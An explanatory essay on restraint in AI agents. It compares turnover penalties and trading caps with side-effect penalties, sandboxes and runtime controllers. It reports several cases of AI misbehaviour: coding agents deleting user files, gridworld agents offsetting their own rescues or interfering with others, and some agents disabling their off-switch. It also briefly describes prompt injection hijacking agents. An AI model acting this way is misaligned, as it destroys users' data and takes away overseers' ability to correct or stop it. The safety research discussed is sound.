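# Turnover penalties and outside limits: should restraint in AI agents be trained in or imposed?

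## Penalties and limits on how much an agent changes

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions for someone, such as trading shares, editing files or sending email. Nearly every action changes something, and changes have drawbacks. A trade costs a fee, and an edit to a shared file may break a colleague's work. The people who build agents therefore want them to change things only when there is a good enough reason. They can train the agent to hold back by itself, or they can limit from outside how much it can change. Investment managers use both methods on their portfolios, and AI researchers have proposed similar ones for agents in general.

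### Policies, objectives and rewards

*Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi, 2026) describes a fairly typical trading model. Each day the model receives recent prices for nine American sector funds, a few numbers that summarise the day's financial news, and the portfolio it already holds. It then outputs a new portfolio, which is the share of money to hold in each fund and in cash. The model's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. A coding agent also has a policy, which takes a request, some files and the output of earlier commands, and produces the next command or edit.

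Training sets the policy's adjustable numbers. The designer writes an objective, a formula that scores how well the policy is doing, and a training procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to raise the score. Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error. The policy tries actions and receives a number called the reward, and the procedure makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The procedure doesn't need to be given the right answers. For a coding agent, the reward may be whether the program passes its tests. The trading agent in *Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* (2025) receives a reward every day, and its objective is the expected sum of those rewards, with later days counting for less.

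A policy trained this way has no incentive to preserve anything the formula leaves out. The coding agent gets the same reward for passing its tests whether it leaves the user's other files alone or wipes them. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace the difficulty to the fact that a reward has to specify both what the task should change and what should stay the same. Designers find the first fairly easy to write down, but find it very hard to list everything that should stay the same. A side effect is a change that the task did not require and that people may mind. One proposed remedy is an impact penalty, a term in the objective that lowers the agent's reward when it changes the world.

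Trading models have a milder form of the same problem. If the objective counts returns but not costs, the model is rewarded for reshuffling the whole portfolio for a tiny expected profit, and the fees then use up that profit. Restraint here means limiting turnover, which is how much of the portfolio the model buys and sells in a period.

### Charging for change, or capping it

A penalty reduces an agent's reward for making changes, while a limit caps how much it may change. A prohibition is a limit of zero. Suppose a trading model is charged 0.1% of the value of everything it buys or sells. It will make any trade that it expects to earn more than the charge, even one that replaces the entire portfolio. If it instead faces no charge but may trade at most a fifth of the portfolio in a day, it can make any trade up to that size, including a pointless one, but no larger trade, however good the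 opportunity. The same difference exists between a coding agent that loses a little reward for each file it alters and one that may alter no more than twenty files.

Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, include both a penalty and a limit in the standard method of choosing a portfolio, where a computer searches for the best trade-off between expected return and risk. They subtract an estimate of trading costs from the expected return, and their method also allows a limit on turnover. They like the limit partly because managers can understand it. Most managers can say how much turnover they will accept, but far fewer could say how much weight to give an abstract term in a formula.

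Every penalty on change needs a weight, which sets how much one unit of change counts against one unit of reward, and this weight need not match any actual expense. *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2026) points out that adding a turnover penalty that grows with the square of each trade has exactly the same mathematical effect as raising the trading cost that the model assumes. The only difference is whether the number represents losses that the market imposes or a client's wish for less trading.

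### In training, or at the moment of action

When restraint operates is a separate question from whether it is a penalty or a hard limit. A penalty in the training objective shapes the policy during training. Once the designer freezes and deploys the network, the system no longer needs to compute the penalty, and only the learned behavior remains. Restraint at run time applies to a single action the agent is about to take, and it can do so even if training ignored restraint completely. Zarei and colleagues point out that a penalty can change "the average policy learned across years of data" without rejecting one dangerous portfolio on a particular day.

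People tend to conflate the two distinctions, using "penalty" for something applied in training and "limit" for something applied at run time. Those are the most familiar combinations, but there are also penalties at run time and limits in training.

| | During training | When the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge for change** | The reward of a trading model subtracts a charge for turnover | A controller scores each possible action, subtracts a charge for cost and risk, and picks the best |
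| **Cap on change** | The network's last layer can put out only portfolios that satisfy the cap | An order limit stops a trade above a set size, or a sandbox blocks edits outside one folder |

*AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) describes a trading agent whose reward falls in proportion to turnover each time it rebalances. The designer can set the penalty weight to match typical market costs. The model of Zarei and colleagues also has a turnover penalty, in addition to a realistic trading cost of 0.10% that already reduces its returns. Given the weights in their reward formula, the penalty is equivalent to raising that cost to roughly 0.12%, so it discourages trading only slightly.

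Coding agents have been trained with a similar incentive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made in the meantime. OpenAI therefore ran reinforcement learning with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. This method rewards restraint, whereas the trading models are penalized for activity, but training responds to the difference between rewards, so the effect is much the same. In both cases, the model can still take the discouraged action.

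In *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, Schneider and Kuhn (2026) trained a trading network that cannot put more than 25% of its money into any one of eleven assets. The network's raw output can be any list of numbers. A final layer starts from a fixed point well inside the region of permitted portfolios, moves in a straight line towards the raw output, and stops before reaching the region's edge. The layer is present throughout training, so the network learns to work with it.

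The cap did not visibly hurt performance. Over five training runs, the capped network averaged a Sharpe ratio (return per unit of volatility) of 0.70 after costs, against 0.65 for a network without the cap, a difference well within the spread between runs. The cap's design matters more. A more common method, which moves each forbidden output to the nearest permitted portfolio, had a ratio of 0.44.

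This cap limits what the model holds, and the objective penalizes turnover separately. A cap on turnover could use the same geometry, but the permitted region would then move every day with the portfolio, and Schneider and Kuhn warn that constraints that vary with the input take more computation. An equivalent for a coding agent is harder to imagine, because its outputs are commands and no simple shape separates the harmless ones from the rest.

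**A charge when the agent acts.** Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, left a tool-using agent exactly as it was and added a separate controller. At each turn the controller considers up to four kinds of move: ask the user, look something up, make a change that the agent can undo, or make one that it cannot. It scores each available kind as

predicted success − λ × interaction cost − η × risk of a critical error

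and the agent then makes the kind of move with the highest score. A critical error is an irreversible action that goes through without the authorisation it needed, and λ and η are penalty weights. To train the controller, the researchers copied the agent's environment at 1,036 decision points, tried every available kind of move from each, and recorded how things turned out.

The controller raised a small agent's overall score by up to 0.0575 on ToolSandbox, a test of multi-step tool use. But it only penalizes irreversible moves, so it still picks one if the predicted success is high enough to outweigh the penalty under the weights in use. Once it has proposed the same kind of move three times in a row, it also stops intervening for the rest of the task, and no penalty applies.

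The clearest example of a cap applied when the agent acts is a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment that restricts which files and networks an agent can reach. OpenAI runs its Codex agents in one by default. The operating system confines edits to the current project folder, and network access is off until the user turns it on. However strongly the agent is disposed to edit a system file, the edit will fail.

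In trading, checks between the model's decision and the market serve the same purpose. Zarei and colleagues use a program that estimates the worst loss each proposed portfolio could plausibly suffer. If the estimate is within budget, the trade goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise the program substitutes the nearest portfolio that meets the loss budget, a volatility ceiling and a turnover cap. When no portfolio meets every condition, the program loosens the conditions in steps, including the turnover cap, and then moves into cash and defensive sectors.

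A sandbox and a pre-trade check are outside limits because something other than the policy enforces them. Schneider and Kuhn's 25% cap is just as firm, but it is part of the policy and stays with it wherever it is used. Boyd and colleagues' turnover limit falls between the two. It is part of the calculation that picks the trades, so an error in that calculation could also make the limit fail.

### Three views on where restraint belongs

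One view is that restraint should mainly be trained into the agent. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) called alignment (getting the model itself to behave as intended) "the primary lever" against misbehaviour and described monitoring as an additional layer. This approach is attractive because a model can take the situation into account. The same delete command may be routine in one folder and disastrous in another, and it is hard to write a fixed rule that distinguishes the two cases.

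Another view is that restraint should be imposed from outside the model, because nobody can yet guarantee what a trained model will do. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker can take over the agent's plan by hiding instructions in a web page or an email. Those instructions can't change a rule enforced by ordinary software. Such a rule can also be very simple, for example that a research agent should have no power to alter bank accounts.

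That last example comes from Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, who argue for doing both. They write that software restrictions lack a sense of context and can make an agent much less useful, that the model's own judgement is too easy to manipulate, and that neither is "sufficient in isolation". Zarei and colleagues also do both, and they measured how the outside check affects returns. In tests on the years 2019 to 2023, the policy without the check earned 12.7% a year and broke the loss budget on about 4% of days. With the check it earned 11.7% and never broke the budget. The check enforces the same budget that defines a breach, so the lack of breaches is not very surprising, and the one-percentage-point drop in annual return is the more useful result.

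Hardly anyone argues for relying only on trained restraint or only on outside limits. OpenAI trains its coding models to leave users' edits alone and also runs them in a sandbox. The disagreement is about which safeguard to rely on when the other fails, and it matters more for general agents than for trading models. A trading model that buys the wrong fund can usually sell it for another fee, but a coding agent often can't undo its mistakes. OpenAI notes that a request as ordinary as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that permanently destroy data. Díaz and colleagues give similar examples involving money and messages. An agent that misreads a button on a complicated website may buy something by accident, and one told to "email Mike" may send a confidential update to the wrong Mike.

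Outside limits get in the way of useful work too, and users respond by loosening them. OpenAI first launched the cloud version of Codex with no network access, then let users choose whether to allow it, because agents often need to download software that the user forgot to install. Some users switch the sandbox off entirely. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted the files of a handful of users in July 2026, usually with the sandbox off. Without the sandbox, those users depended largely on whatever restraint the model had learned.

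## How a turnover penalty works inside a trading model

For a single period, a trading model with a turnover penalty has the objective

return − c × turnover

where c is the cost rate, such as 0.001 for a charge of 0.1%.

### Measuring turnover

Price movements change a portfolio's weights even when nobody trades. Suppose a model puts half its money into each of two funds, and the first fund then rises by 10% while the second stays flat. The portfolio is now worth 1.05 times its old value. The first fund makes up 0.55/1.05 of it, or 52.4%, and the second makes up the other 47.6%. These are the drifted weights. Turnover is the absolute difference between the new weight and the drifted weight, summed over all assets:

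turnover = Σ |new weight − drifted weight|

If the model now moves to 60% and 40%, it buys 7.6% of the portfolio's value in the first fund and sells the same amount of the second, so turnover is 15.2%. At a cost rate of 0.1%, the charge is about 0.015% of the portfolio.

The sum counts every switch between funds twice, once as a sale and once as a purchase, so Schneider and Kuhn halve it before applying their cost rate. A quoted penalty weight is hard to interpret without knowing whether its designer did the same.

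Some designers ignore the drift. Khubiyev, Semenov and colleagues (2026), in *Finance-Grounded Optimization For Algorithmic Trading*, and *AlphaZeroBeta* both compare each day's weights with those chosen the day before. In the two-fund example, that formula applies no penalty for returning to 50% and 50%, although this takes trades worth 4.8% of the portfolio, and it penalizes a model that makes no trades for 4.8% turnover. The error is usually small for models that trade every day, because prices rarely move by 10% overnight. It matters more for Khubiyev and colleagues, whose models trade 61 cryptocurrencies. *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* avoids the problem by counting shares instead of weights, because price changes don't affect the number of shares the model holds.

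### Why the policy needs to know what it holds

If trading is free, the best portfolio depends only on the model's forecast for each asset. Once trading costs money, it also depends on the model's current holdings. The same forecast can justify a purchase from one starting portfolio and no trade from another, so a policy needs its current holdings as an input to distinguish the two cases.

*AlphaZeroBeta* receives its current portfolio weights each day, together with market-wide signals and data on each share. The turnover charge makes every reward depend on earlier choices, because the charge for moving to a new portfolio depends on what the agent already holds. The agent starts each test period with no holdings and has to build a portfolio. Its weights take about ten trading days to settle, and performance dips slightly in the meantime.

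Not every model with a turnover charge gets this information. Schneider and Kuhn's network receives recent returns, volatilities and correlations with the market, but not its own previous weights. The options-trading networks in *Taming the Greeks* (Tan, Roberts and Zohren, 2026) don't receive theirs either. Both designs use a network with memory, which can in principle estimate its holdings from the signals it has already processed. Without such an estimate, training can reduce turnover only by making the output less sensitive to inputs that fluctuate.

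Herculano (2026), in *Bayesian Parametric Portfolio Policies*, uses a policy simple enough to show this directly. It is a plain formula rather than a neural network. Each month it sets the investor's positions in five "factors", which are standard portfolios such as one that buys cheap shares and sells expensive ones short. Each position is a weighted sum of 242 predictors plus a constant, with limits on its size. Before those limits apply, the change in a position from one month to the next is just the coefficients multiplied by the changes in the predictors:

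change in position = Σ coefficient × change in predictor

A penalty on that change most heavily penalizes the coefficients of predictors that vary a lot from month to month. The constant never changes, so it is not penalized. Annual turnover fell from 5.01 without the penalty to 1.20 at the strongest setting. Some of the remaining trading probably comes from re-estimating the coefficients every month, which the penalty does not cover.

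### How the charge reaches the network's parameters

During training, Schneider and Kuhn use backpropagation to find which way to move each of the network's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. Backpropagation starts from the final score and works backwards through the calculation to find how much a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the score. This is possible because the return and the turnover are both explicit formulas in the portfolio weights.

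The charge adds a term to that calculation. A slightly higher weight costs an extra c per unit when the model is buying an asset, and saves c per unit when it is selling, because the model sells less. Tomorrow's trade starts from today's weights, so tomorrow's charge also affects how training adjusts today's choice.

The absolute value has a sharp corner at the point where the model does not trade, and the slope jumps there from −c to +c. This is a small technical difficulty, so Schneider and Kuhn replace the absolute value with a smooth curve during training. They use the exact turnover when they test the finished network.

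Tan and colleagues subtract cost times turnover from each day's return, then compute the Sharpe ratio from the result. They train the model directly to raise that ratio, so the charge affects both the average return and its variability.

*AlphaZeroBeta* uses a policy-gradient method, which does not need the slope of the reward formula. The agent receives each reward with the turnover charge already subtracted. A second output of the network predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. When a portfolio leads to more reward than predicted, training makes similar choices more likely, and when it leads to less, training makes them less likely. The prediction covers later days as well as the current one, so training can still favor an expensive purchase if the position earns enough over the following weeks.

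John Moody and Matthew Saffell trained a trading model on returns after costs in *Learning to Trade via Direct Reinforcement* (2001). The model received its own previous position as an input, and its profit formula subtracted a charge for each change of position. Bryan Lim, Stefan Zohren and Stephen Roberts applied the charge to deep networks in *Enhancing Time-Series Momentum Strategies Using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and called it turnover regularisation. Zohren and Roberts also worked on *Taming the Greeks*, which uses the same kind of charge.

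### The no-trade band

A small example shows what the charge does to the best decision. Take a model that divides its money between one risky fund and cash. Let w be the share it puts in the fund and w₀ the share it held before trading. The model maximises

0.06w − 0.1w² − 0.01|w − w₀|

The first term is an expected return of 6% on the money in the fund. The second is a charge for risk, which grows with the square of the position. The third is a 1% turnover charge, which for simplicity counts only the trade in the fund, not the matching change in cash.

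Without the turnover charge, the gain from adding a little more of the fund is the slope of the first two terms, 0.06 − 0.2w. This is positive below w = 0.30 and negative above it, so the best weight is 0.30, whatever the model held before.

With the charge, a purchase has to earn an extra 0.01 per unit. The gain from buying becomes

0.06 − 0.2w − 0.01 = 0.05 − 0.2w

which reaches zero at w = 0.25. A model that holds less than 0.25 should buy until it gets there and then stop. For a sale, the gain per unit sold is the slope with its sign reversed, less the charge:

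0.2w − 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.2w − 0.07

This is positive only above w = 0.35, so a model that holds more should sell down to 0.35. In the no-trade band, between 0.25 and 0.35, neither buying nor selling gains enough to cover the charge, so the best decision is to do nothing.

Starting from a weight of 0.20, the model should therefore buy up to 0.25, although 0.30 would be the best weight if trading were free. The total score is 0.00800 if it stays at 0.20, 0.00825 if it moves to 0.25, and 0.00800 again if it moves to 0.30, because the charge then cancels the entire gain.

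In general, if the objective is aw − bw² − c|w − w₀|, the band runs from (a − c)/2b to (a + c)/2b. Doubling the cost rate c doubles the band's width, and doubling the risk charge b halves it. Changing the expected return a moves the band without changing its width. If the forecast in the example rises from 6% to 8%, the band moves to 0.35 to 0.45, and a model that holds 0.30 can increase its objective by buying up to 0.35.

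So the amount of trading depends on the forecasts as well as on the charge. *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* contains a clean test of this, because its predictive signal is an artificial mix of actual future returns and random noise, in proportions the researchers choose. With the same cost settings, the policy traded 54% of its portfolio over a 31-day period when the signal was weaker and 115% when it was stronger.

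The example covers only one period, which makes the turnover charge look heavier than it would be for a long-term holding. The charge applies once, but the purchase may earn returns for months. Suppose the same 6% return and the same risk charge apply for two periods. The gains from a better position double, the turnover charge stays the same, and the band for the first trade narrows to between 0.275 and 0.325. A reinforcement-learning agent that maximises the sum of its future rewards can learn to take this into account.

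The network has to learn the band through parameter adjustments in training, since nobody writes it in, and a real network will only approximate it. The smoothing that Schneider and Kuhn use in training also blurs the band slightly, because rounding the corner in the charge makes very small trades almost free. A policy trained this way may therefore make tiny trades where the exact charge would favor none.

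### Quadratic costs and partial moves

A charge that grows with the square of the trade produces different behavior. Replace the last term of the example with 0.1(w − w₀)². Setting the slope to zero gives

0.06 − 0.2w − 0.2(w − w₀) = 0

and so w = 0.15 + 0.5w₀, which is exactly halfway between the old weight and 0.30. There is no band. The first sliver of a trade costs almost nothing, so unless the model is already at 0.30, some trade is always worth making. Large trades are expensive, so the model never goes the whole way at once.

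| Weight before trading | No charge | Charge proportional to the trade | Charge on the square of the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

From 0.20, both charges happen to give the same first move, to 0.25. If the same decision repeats under the same conditions, the model with the proportional charge stays at 0.25, while the model with the quadratic charge moves to 0.275, then 0.2875, and so on towards 0.30. In general, the quadratic model closes a fraction b/(b + k) of the remaining gap each time, where k is the weight on the squared trade, so a heavier charge makes the steps smaller but does not stop them.

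The economists Nicolae Gârleanu and Lasse Heje Pedersen worked out the many-period version in 2013. In their model, the investor moves part of the way each period towards a portfolio that also accounts for where the best weights are likely to be later. The investor therefore trades less on a signal that will soon fade than on one that will last.

Both kinds of cost exist in real markets. The cost of commissions and of the gap between buying and selling prices is roughly proportional to the size of the trade. A large order also pushes the price against the buyer. In a simple model, doubling the order doubles the price move, and the buyer pays the worse price on twice as many shares, so this part of the cost quadruples.

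Herculano's test deducts proportional costs, but the penalty in the estimation is quadratic because the sharp corner of a proportional charge would make the calculation harder. The two charges are equal when a position changes by 2/κ in a month, where κ is the strength of the penalty, so at κ = 80 they are equal at a change of 0.025. The penalty is lighter than the proportional cost for smaller changes and heavier for larger ones, reaching four times that cost at a change of 0.10. Swapping one form for the other therefore changes which trades the model avoids, even if the average charge stays the same.

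### A market cost or a stated preference

Training only ever uses the total charge, so it can't distinguish a real trading cost from a client's wish for less trading. *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* gives the algebra for quadratic charges. Its trading cost is η/Δt times the sum of price times the squared change in shares, where η is the cost parameter and Δt is the length of a trading day in years. A separate turnover penalty would be λ times the same sum. Adding the two gives

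(η/Δt + λ) × sum = (η + λΔt)/Δt × sum

which is what the model would face if it had no penalty and a cost parameter of η + λΔt. The experiments use η = 0.0001. With 252 trading days in a year, a penalty weight of about 0.025 would have the same effect as doubling that parameter.

The same holds for proportional charges. The 1% in the worked example could be a 1% fee, or a 0.4% fee plus a 0.6% penalty that nobody pays, and the band would be the same. The investor's result would differ, because only the fee takes money from the portfolio. If the real fee is 0.4%, the best move from 0.20 is to buy up to 0.28, for a score of 0.00864 after the fee. The penalised model stops at 0.25 and scores 0.00855. The investor gives up the difference of 0.00009, or about 0.01% of the portfolio, in return for less trading.

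This is a good reason to keep the two numbers separate in the code, even though training adds them together. Someone can check a market cost against the prices that real orders obtained, and should update it when the market changes. A preference comes from the client's mandate, so such data can't show that it is wrong, and it should not change when fees fall. Herculano's penalty separates the two by giving each factor its own estimated trading cost and using a single multiplier, κ, to set how much weight all these costs get in the estimation.

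The equivalence holds only when the two charges have the same form. Adding a quadratic penalty to a proportional fee is not the same as raising the fee, because a quadratic penalty leads to partial moves and a proportional fee leads to a no-trade band. The units can also differ. The main term in AlphaZeroBeta's reward is the return in excess of the market index, divided by the portfolio's recent volatility, and the turnover charge is subtracted from the result. Multiplying through by volatility converts the charge to money terms, where it equals the penalty weight times volatility. The same weight therefore discourages trading twice as much when the portfolio is twice as volatile, whether or not fees have gone up.

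A model can also discourage turnover without an explicit turnover penalty. SciPhy's objective penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy, whose typical trades are small adjustments to the existing portfolio. If the designer narrows the range of trades that the reference policy makes, the trained policy trades less, even though every cost parameter stays the same.

### When the penalty stops the model from trading

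In the worked example, the no-trade band widens as the cost rate rises. At a rate of 0.06, it stretches from 0 to 0.60. A model that starts in cash then never buys the fund, even though the best weight without the charge is still 0.30, because the charge on the first purchase is as large as the expected return. A model that starts with 0.50 in the fund also stays there, so the final portfolio depends on where the model began.

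A policy that can't observe its holdings gets stuck in another way. It minimizes the turnover penalty by ignoring the signals and producing nearly the same weights every day. Financial data probably makes this more likely. The charge for a trade is certain, while the benefit is small on average and varies a great deal, so the policy can learn the charge much more easily than the benefit.

Khubiyev and colleagues describe this as a practical problem. They argue that a penalty proportional to turnover often pushes learned strategies towards nearly static portfolios, which save on costs but no longer respond to short-term changes in the market. They propose a penalty with a floor as well as a ceiling:

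penalty = λ × [max(0, turnover − ceiling) + max(0, floor − turnover)]

Turnover here means the model's daily average. In their experiments λ is 1, the ceiling is 1.0 and the floor is 0.3. A model with a turnover of 0.5 incurs no penalty, one at 1.2 incurs a penalty of 0.2, and one that never trades incurs a penalty of 0.3. The band in what they call a band penalty is a range of turnover that the designer chooses, whereas the no-trade band is a range of portfolio weights that follows from the costs.

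Their test results do not show the floor working. With the band penalty, one of their networks had an average turnover of 0.04, far below the floor of 0.3 and no higher than that of a buy-and-hold portfolio. The same network averaged 0.03 with an ordinary proportional penalty. Similar networks with other objectives and no turnover term averaged between 0.10 and 0.22, so the band penalty does not seem to have encouraged trading. The penalty for trading too little may have been too small to have much effect, since it is at most 0.3 and the network's main objective divides profit by its variance, which can produce very large numbers.

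A floor is also questionable in principle. When a model is inside its no-trade band, its best decision is not to trade, and a model that holds 0.28 in the worked example would lose money by trading just to reach a quota. The floor makes sense only if the designer already knows that a good strategy for this market has to trade a certain amount. Khubiyev and colleagues did not include transaction costs in their experiments, so their results can't show whether the extra trading would have earned more than it cost.

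Tan and colleagues faced a related problem with a penalty on risk rather than turnover. They wanted their options portfolios to depend less on whether share prices rise or fall. A simple penalty on that exposure is proportional to the size of the positions, so the network can lower it by shrinking every position towards zero. They divided the exposure by the total size of the positions, so that shrinking them all equally no longer lowers the penalty.

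A turnover charge can have the same weakness. If it is a separate term next to a Sharpe ratio, halving every position halves the charge and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the model can improve its score by shrinking its positions. *Taming the Greeks* avoids this by subtracting the charge from returns before computing the Sharpe ratio. Halving every position then halves both the net return and the volatility, so the score stays the same.

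Herculano's results suggest that a strong penalty need not stop a portfolio from trading. Raising the penalty eightfold, from κ = 80 to κ = 640, reduced annual turnover only from 1.51 to 1.20. The positions still responded to slow-moving predictors, which cause little turnover and so incur little penalty.

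## How a penalty on side effects works in an AI agent

A portfolio is a list of weights, so a trading firm can compute exactly how much it has changed. An agent that moves objects or edits files comes with no such list. Before a designer can charge it for side effects, somebody has to decide what counts as a change, and what to compare the world with. Most proposals share one basic formula:

reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

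A state is a complete description of the agent's world at one moment. The baseline is the state the designer compares the current one to, d is the measure of how far apart the two are, and λ is the penalty weight. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats the baseline and the measure as separate choices, because a bad baseline and a bad measure mislead the agent in different ways.

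Two of their examples show what the formula is for. In one, an agent has to cross a room, and a vase stands in the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, so a flat ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but also rule out the omelette. With a suitable weight, a penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

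### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. Their agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts, and they averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the behavior the designer wants and 0 is the unsafe behavior the test is meant to detect.

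In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. The agent can reach its goal square equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. When the penalty is based on changes from the starting state, eaten sushi counts no matter who ate it, so the agent learned to take the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. It scored 0 with two of the three measures tested, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

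The remedy is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this inaction baseline causes a new problem. On a second conveyor belt, a vase will fall off the end and break unless the agent takes it off, which earns 50 points. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the penalty applies at every later step. With several versions of the penalty, the agent learned to rescue the vase, collect the points, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting. Again the agent did worse than one with no penalty, which scored 0.98.

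*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Under this stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, in the same step that it receives the 50 points. After that, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent would gain nothing by putting it back. The agent also has no reason to interfere with the sushi, because the customer would still eat it if the agent did nothing for a step.

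The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the moving belt, the vase is intact at that step with or without the action, so the agent gets no penalty. By the time the vase breaks, one step of inaction would no longer save it, so it is broken in the baseline too. To catch such effects, the designer has to simulate the future twice, once from the state after the action and once from the state without it, with the agent doing nothing in both simulations. These simulations, called rollouts, require a model of how the world works.

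### Relative reachability

A simple way to measure change is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

where N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes slow routes count for less. If γ is 1, R is the probability of ever getting to y. The simple measure is then 1 − R(current; baseline).

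This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent can no longer return to the baseline state, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. In another of the gridworlds, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it will stay permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The agent can't restore the exact baseline after either push, because even when the box can be pushed back, doing so leaves the agent on the wrong side of it. Both pushes therefore receive the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter route, pushing the box into the corner. With this measure, the agent scored 0 under every baseline.

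Relative reachability looks at all states instead of one. It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

d = (1/number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s. Because of the max, the penalty counts only losses of reachability, so making a new state reachable neither raises nor lowers it. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state in which the box is elsewhere unreachable. That is a much larger loss than pushing it to the right would cause, and with this measure the agent learned to take the longer route.

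A small grid with two rows of three squares illustrates the arithmetic. The agent starts at the top left, loses 1 point for each move, and gets 10 points for reaching the top right. A vase stands on the top middle square and breaks if the agent steps there. The direct route takes two moves and breaks the vase, while the detour along the bottom row takes four.

This world has 11 states: five with the vase intact, since the agent can't be on the vase's square, and six with it broken. With γ at 1, the agent can reach all 11 while the vase is intact, but only the six broken-vase states afterward. Breaking the vase therefore gives d = 5/11, or about 0.45, and the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for this once. The direct route saves two points in moves, so the agent takes the longer route if λ is above 4.4. The longer route loses points only for its four moves, whatever the value of λ, because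 the agent can reverse each of them.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues generalize this idea. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it learns how well it could pursue each of them from any situation. It then pays for actions that change the answer:

penalty = (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

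Here n is the number of auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total score on goal i that the agent could still get after taking action a in state s. The baseline is stepwise inaction. The first version of the method also divided the sum by a measure of how much the agent could achieve overall, so that the units of the auxiliary goals would not matter.

Suppose the agent in the small grid has two auxiliary goals. The first gives a point for every step in which the vase is intact, and the second gives a point for every step the agent spends on the bottom right square. Each step counts for 10% less than the one before, so a point at every step forever is worth 10 in total. Stepping onto the vase lowers the value of the first goal from 10 to 0. Ordinary moves don't affect that value, but they change the value of the second goal a little because they take the agent closer to the bottom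 right square or further away.

| Route | Cost of moves | Change on "keep the vase" | Change on "stand bottom right" | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, over the vase | 2 | 10 | 1.71 | 5.86 |
| Way round | 4 | 0 | 3.71 | 1.86 |

The way round loses two more points to moves and avoids 4.0 units of change, so it is better once λ is above 0.5. But AUP also penalizes ordinary movement. If λ is above about 3.2, the penalty for the way round exceeds the six points the agent would earn from the trip, and the best policy is to stay put. Useful values of λ are therefore between 0.5 and about 3.2.

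AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses because Turner and colleagues wanted to deter agents from disabling their off-switches. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal than one about to be shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing all differences can also discourage the agent from making desirable changes.

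Turner and colleagues tested these choices one at a time in five gridworlds. Every version of the penalty passed the two tests that involved jamming a box in a corner or bumping into a person. The other three tests separated them:

| Design | Leaves its off-switch alone | Doesn't undo its own rescue | Doesn't interfere with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP (stepwise baseline, gains and losses) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
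| AUP with the starting state as baseline | No | Yes | No |
| AUP with inaction from the start | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP that counts only losses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability with inaction from the start | No | No | Yes |

Relative reachability looks worse here than it probably should. It failed because of its baseline and because it counted only losses, and Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their choices for both. One entry also depends on the implementation. When Krakovna and colleagues ran the same kind of off-switch test, agents with penalties that used the starting-state baseline left the switch alone.

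The AUP agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and could simulate nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch. It compared only one step of acting with one step of waiting, so it treated disabling the switch as gaining one extra step of operation. At the discount the researchers used, staying on permanently was worth 250 times as much as that one step.

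The auxiliary goals in these tests were random, and nobody told the agent about boxes or people. Five goals were enough in the box test. If goals were unrelated to one another, a designer would have to generate an enormous number before any resembled "don't have side effects". Turner and colleagues take the small number as support for their view that the ability to achieve one goal is usually linked to the ability to achieve others. A jammed box interferes with many goals, so a random sample is likely to include some of them.

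### The SafeLife experiments

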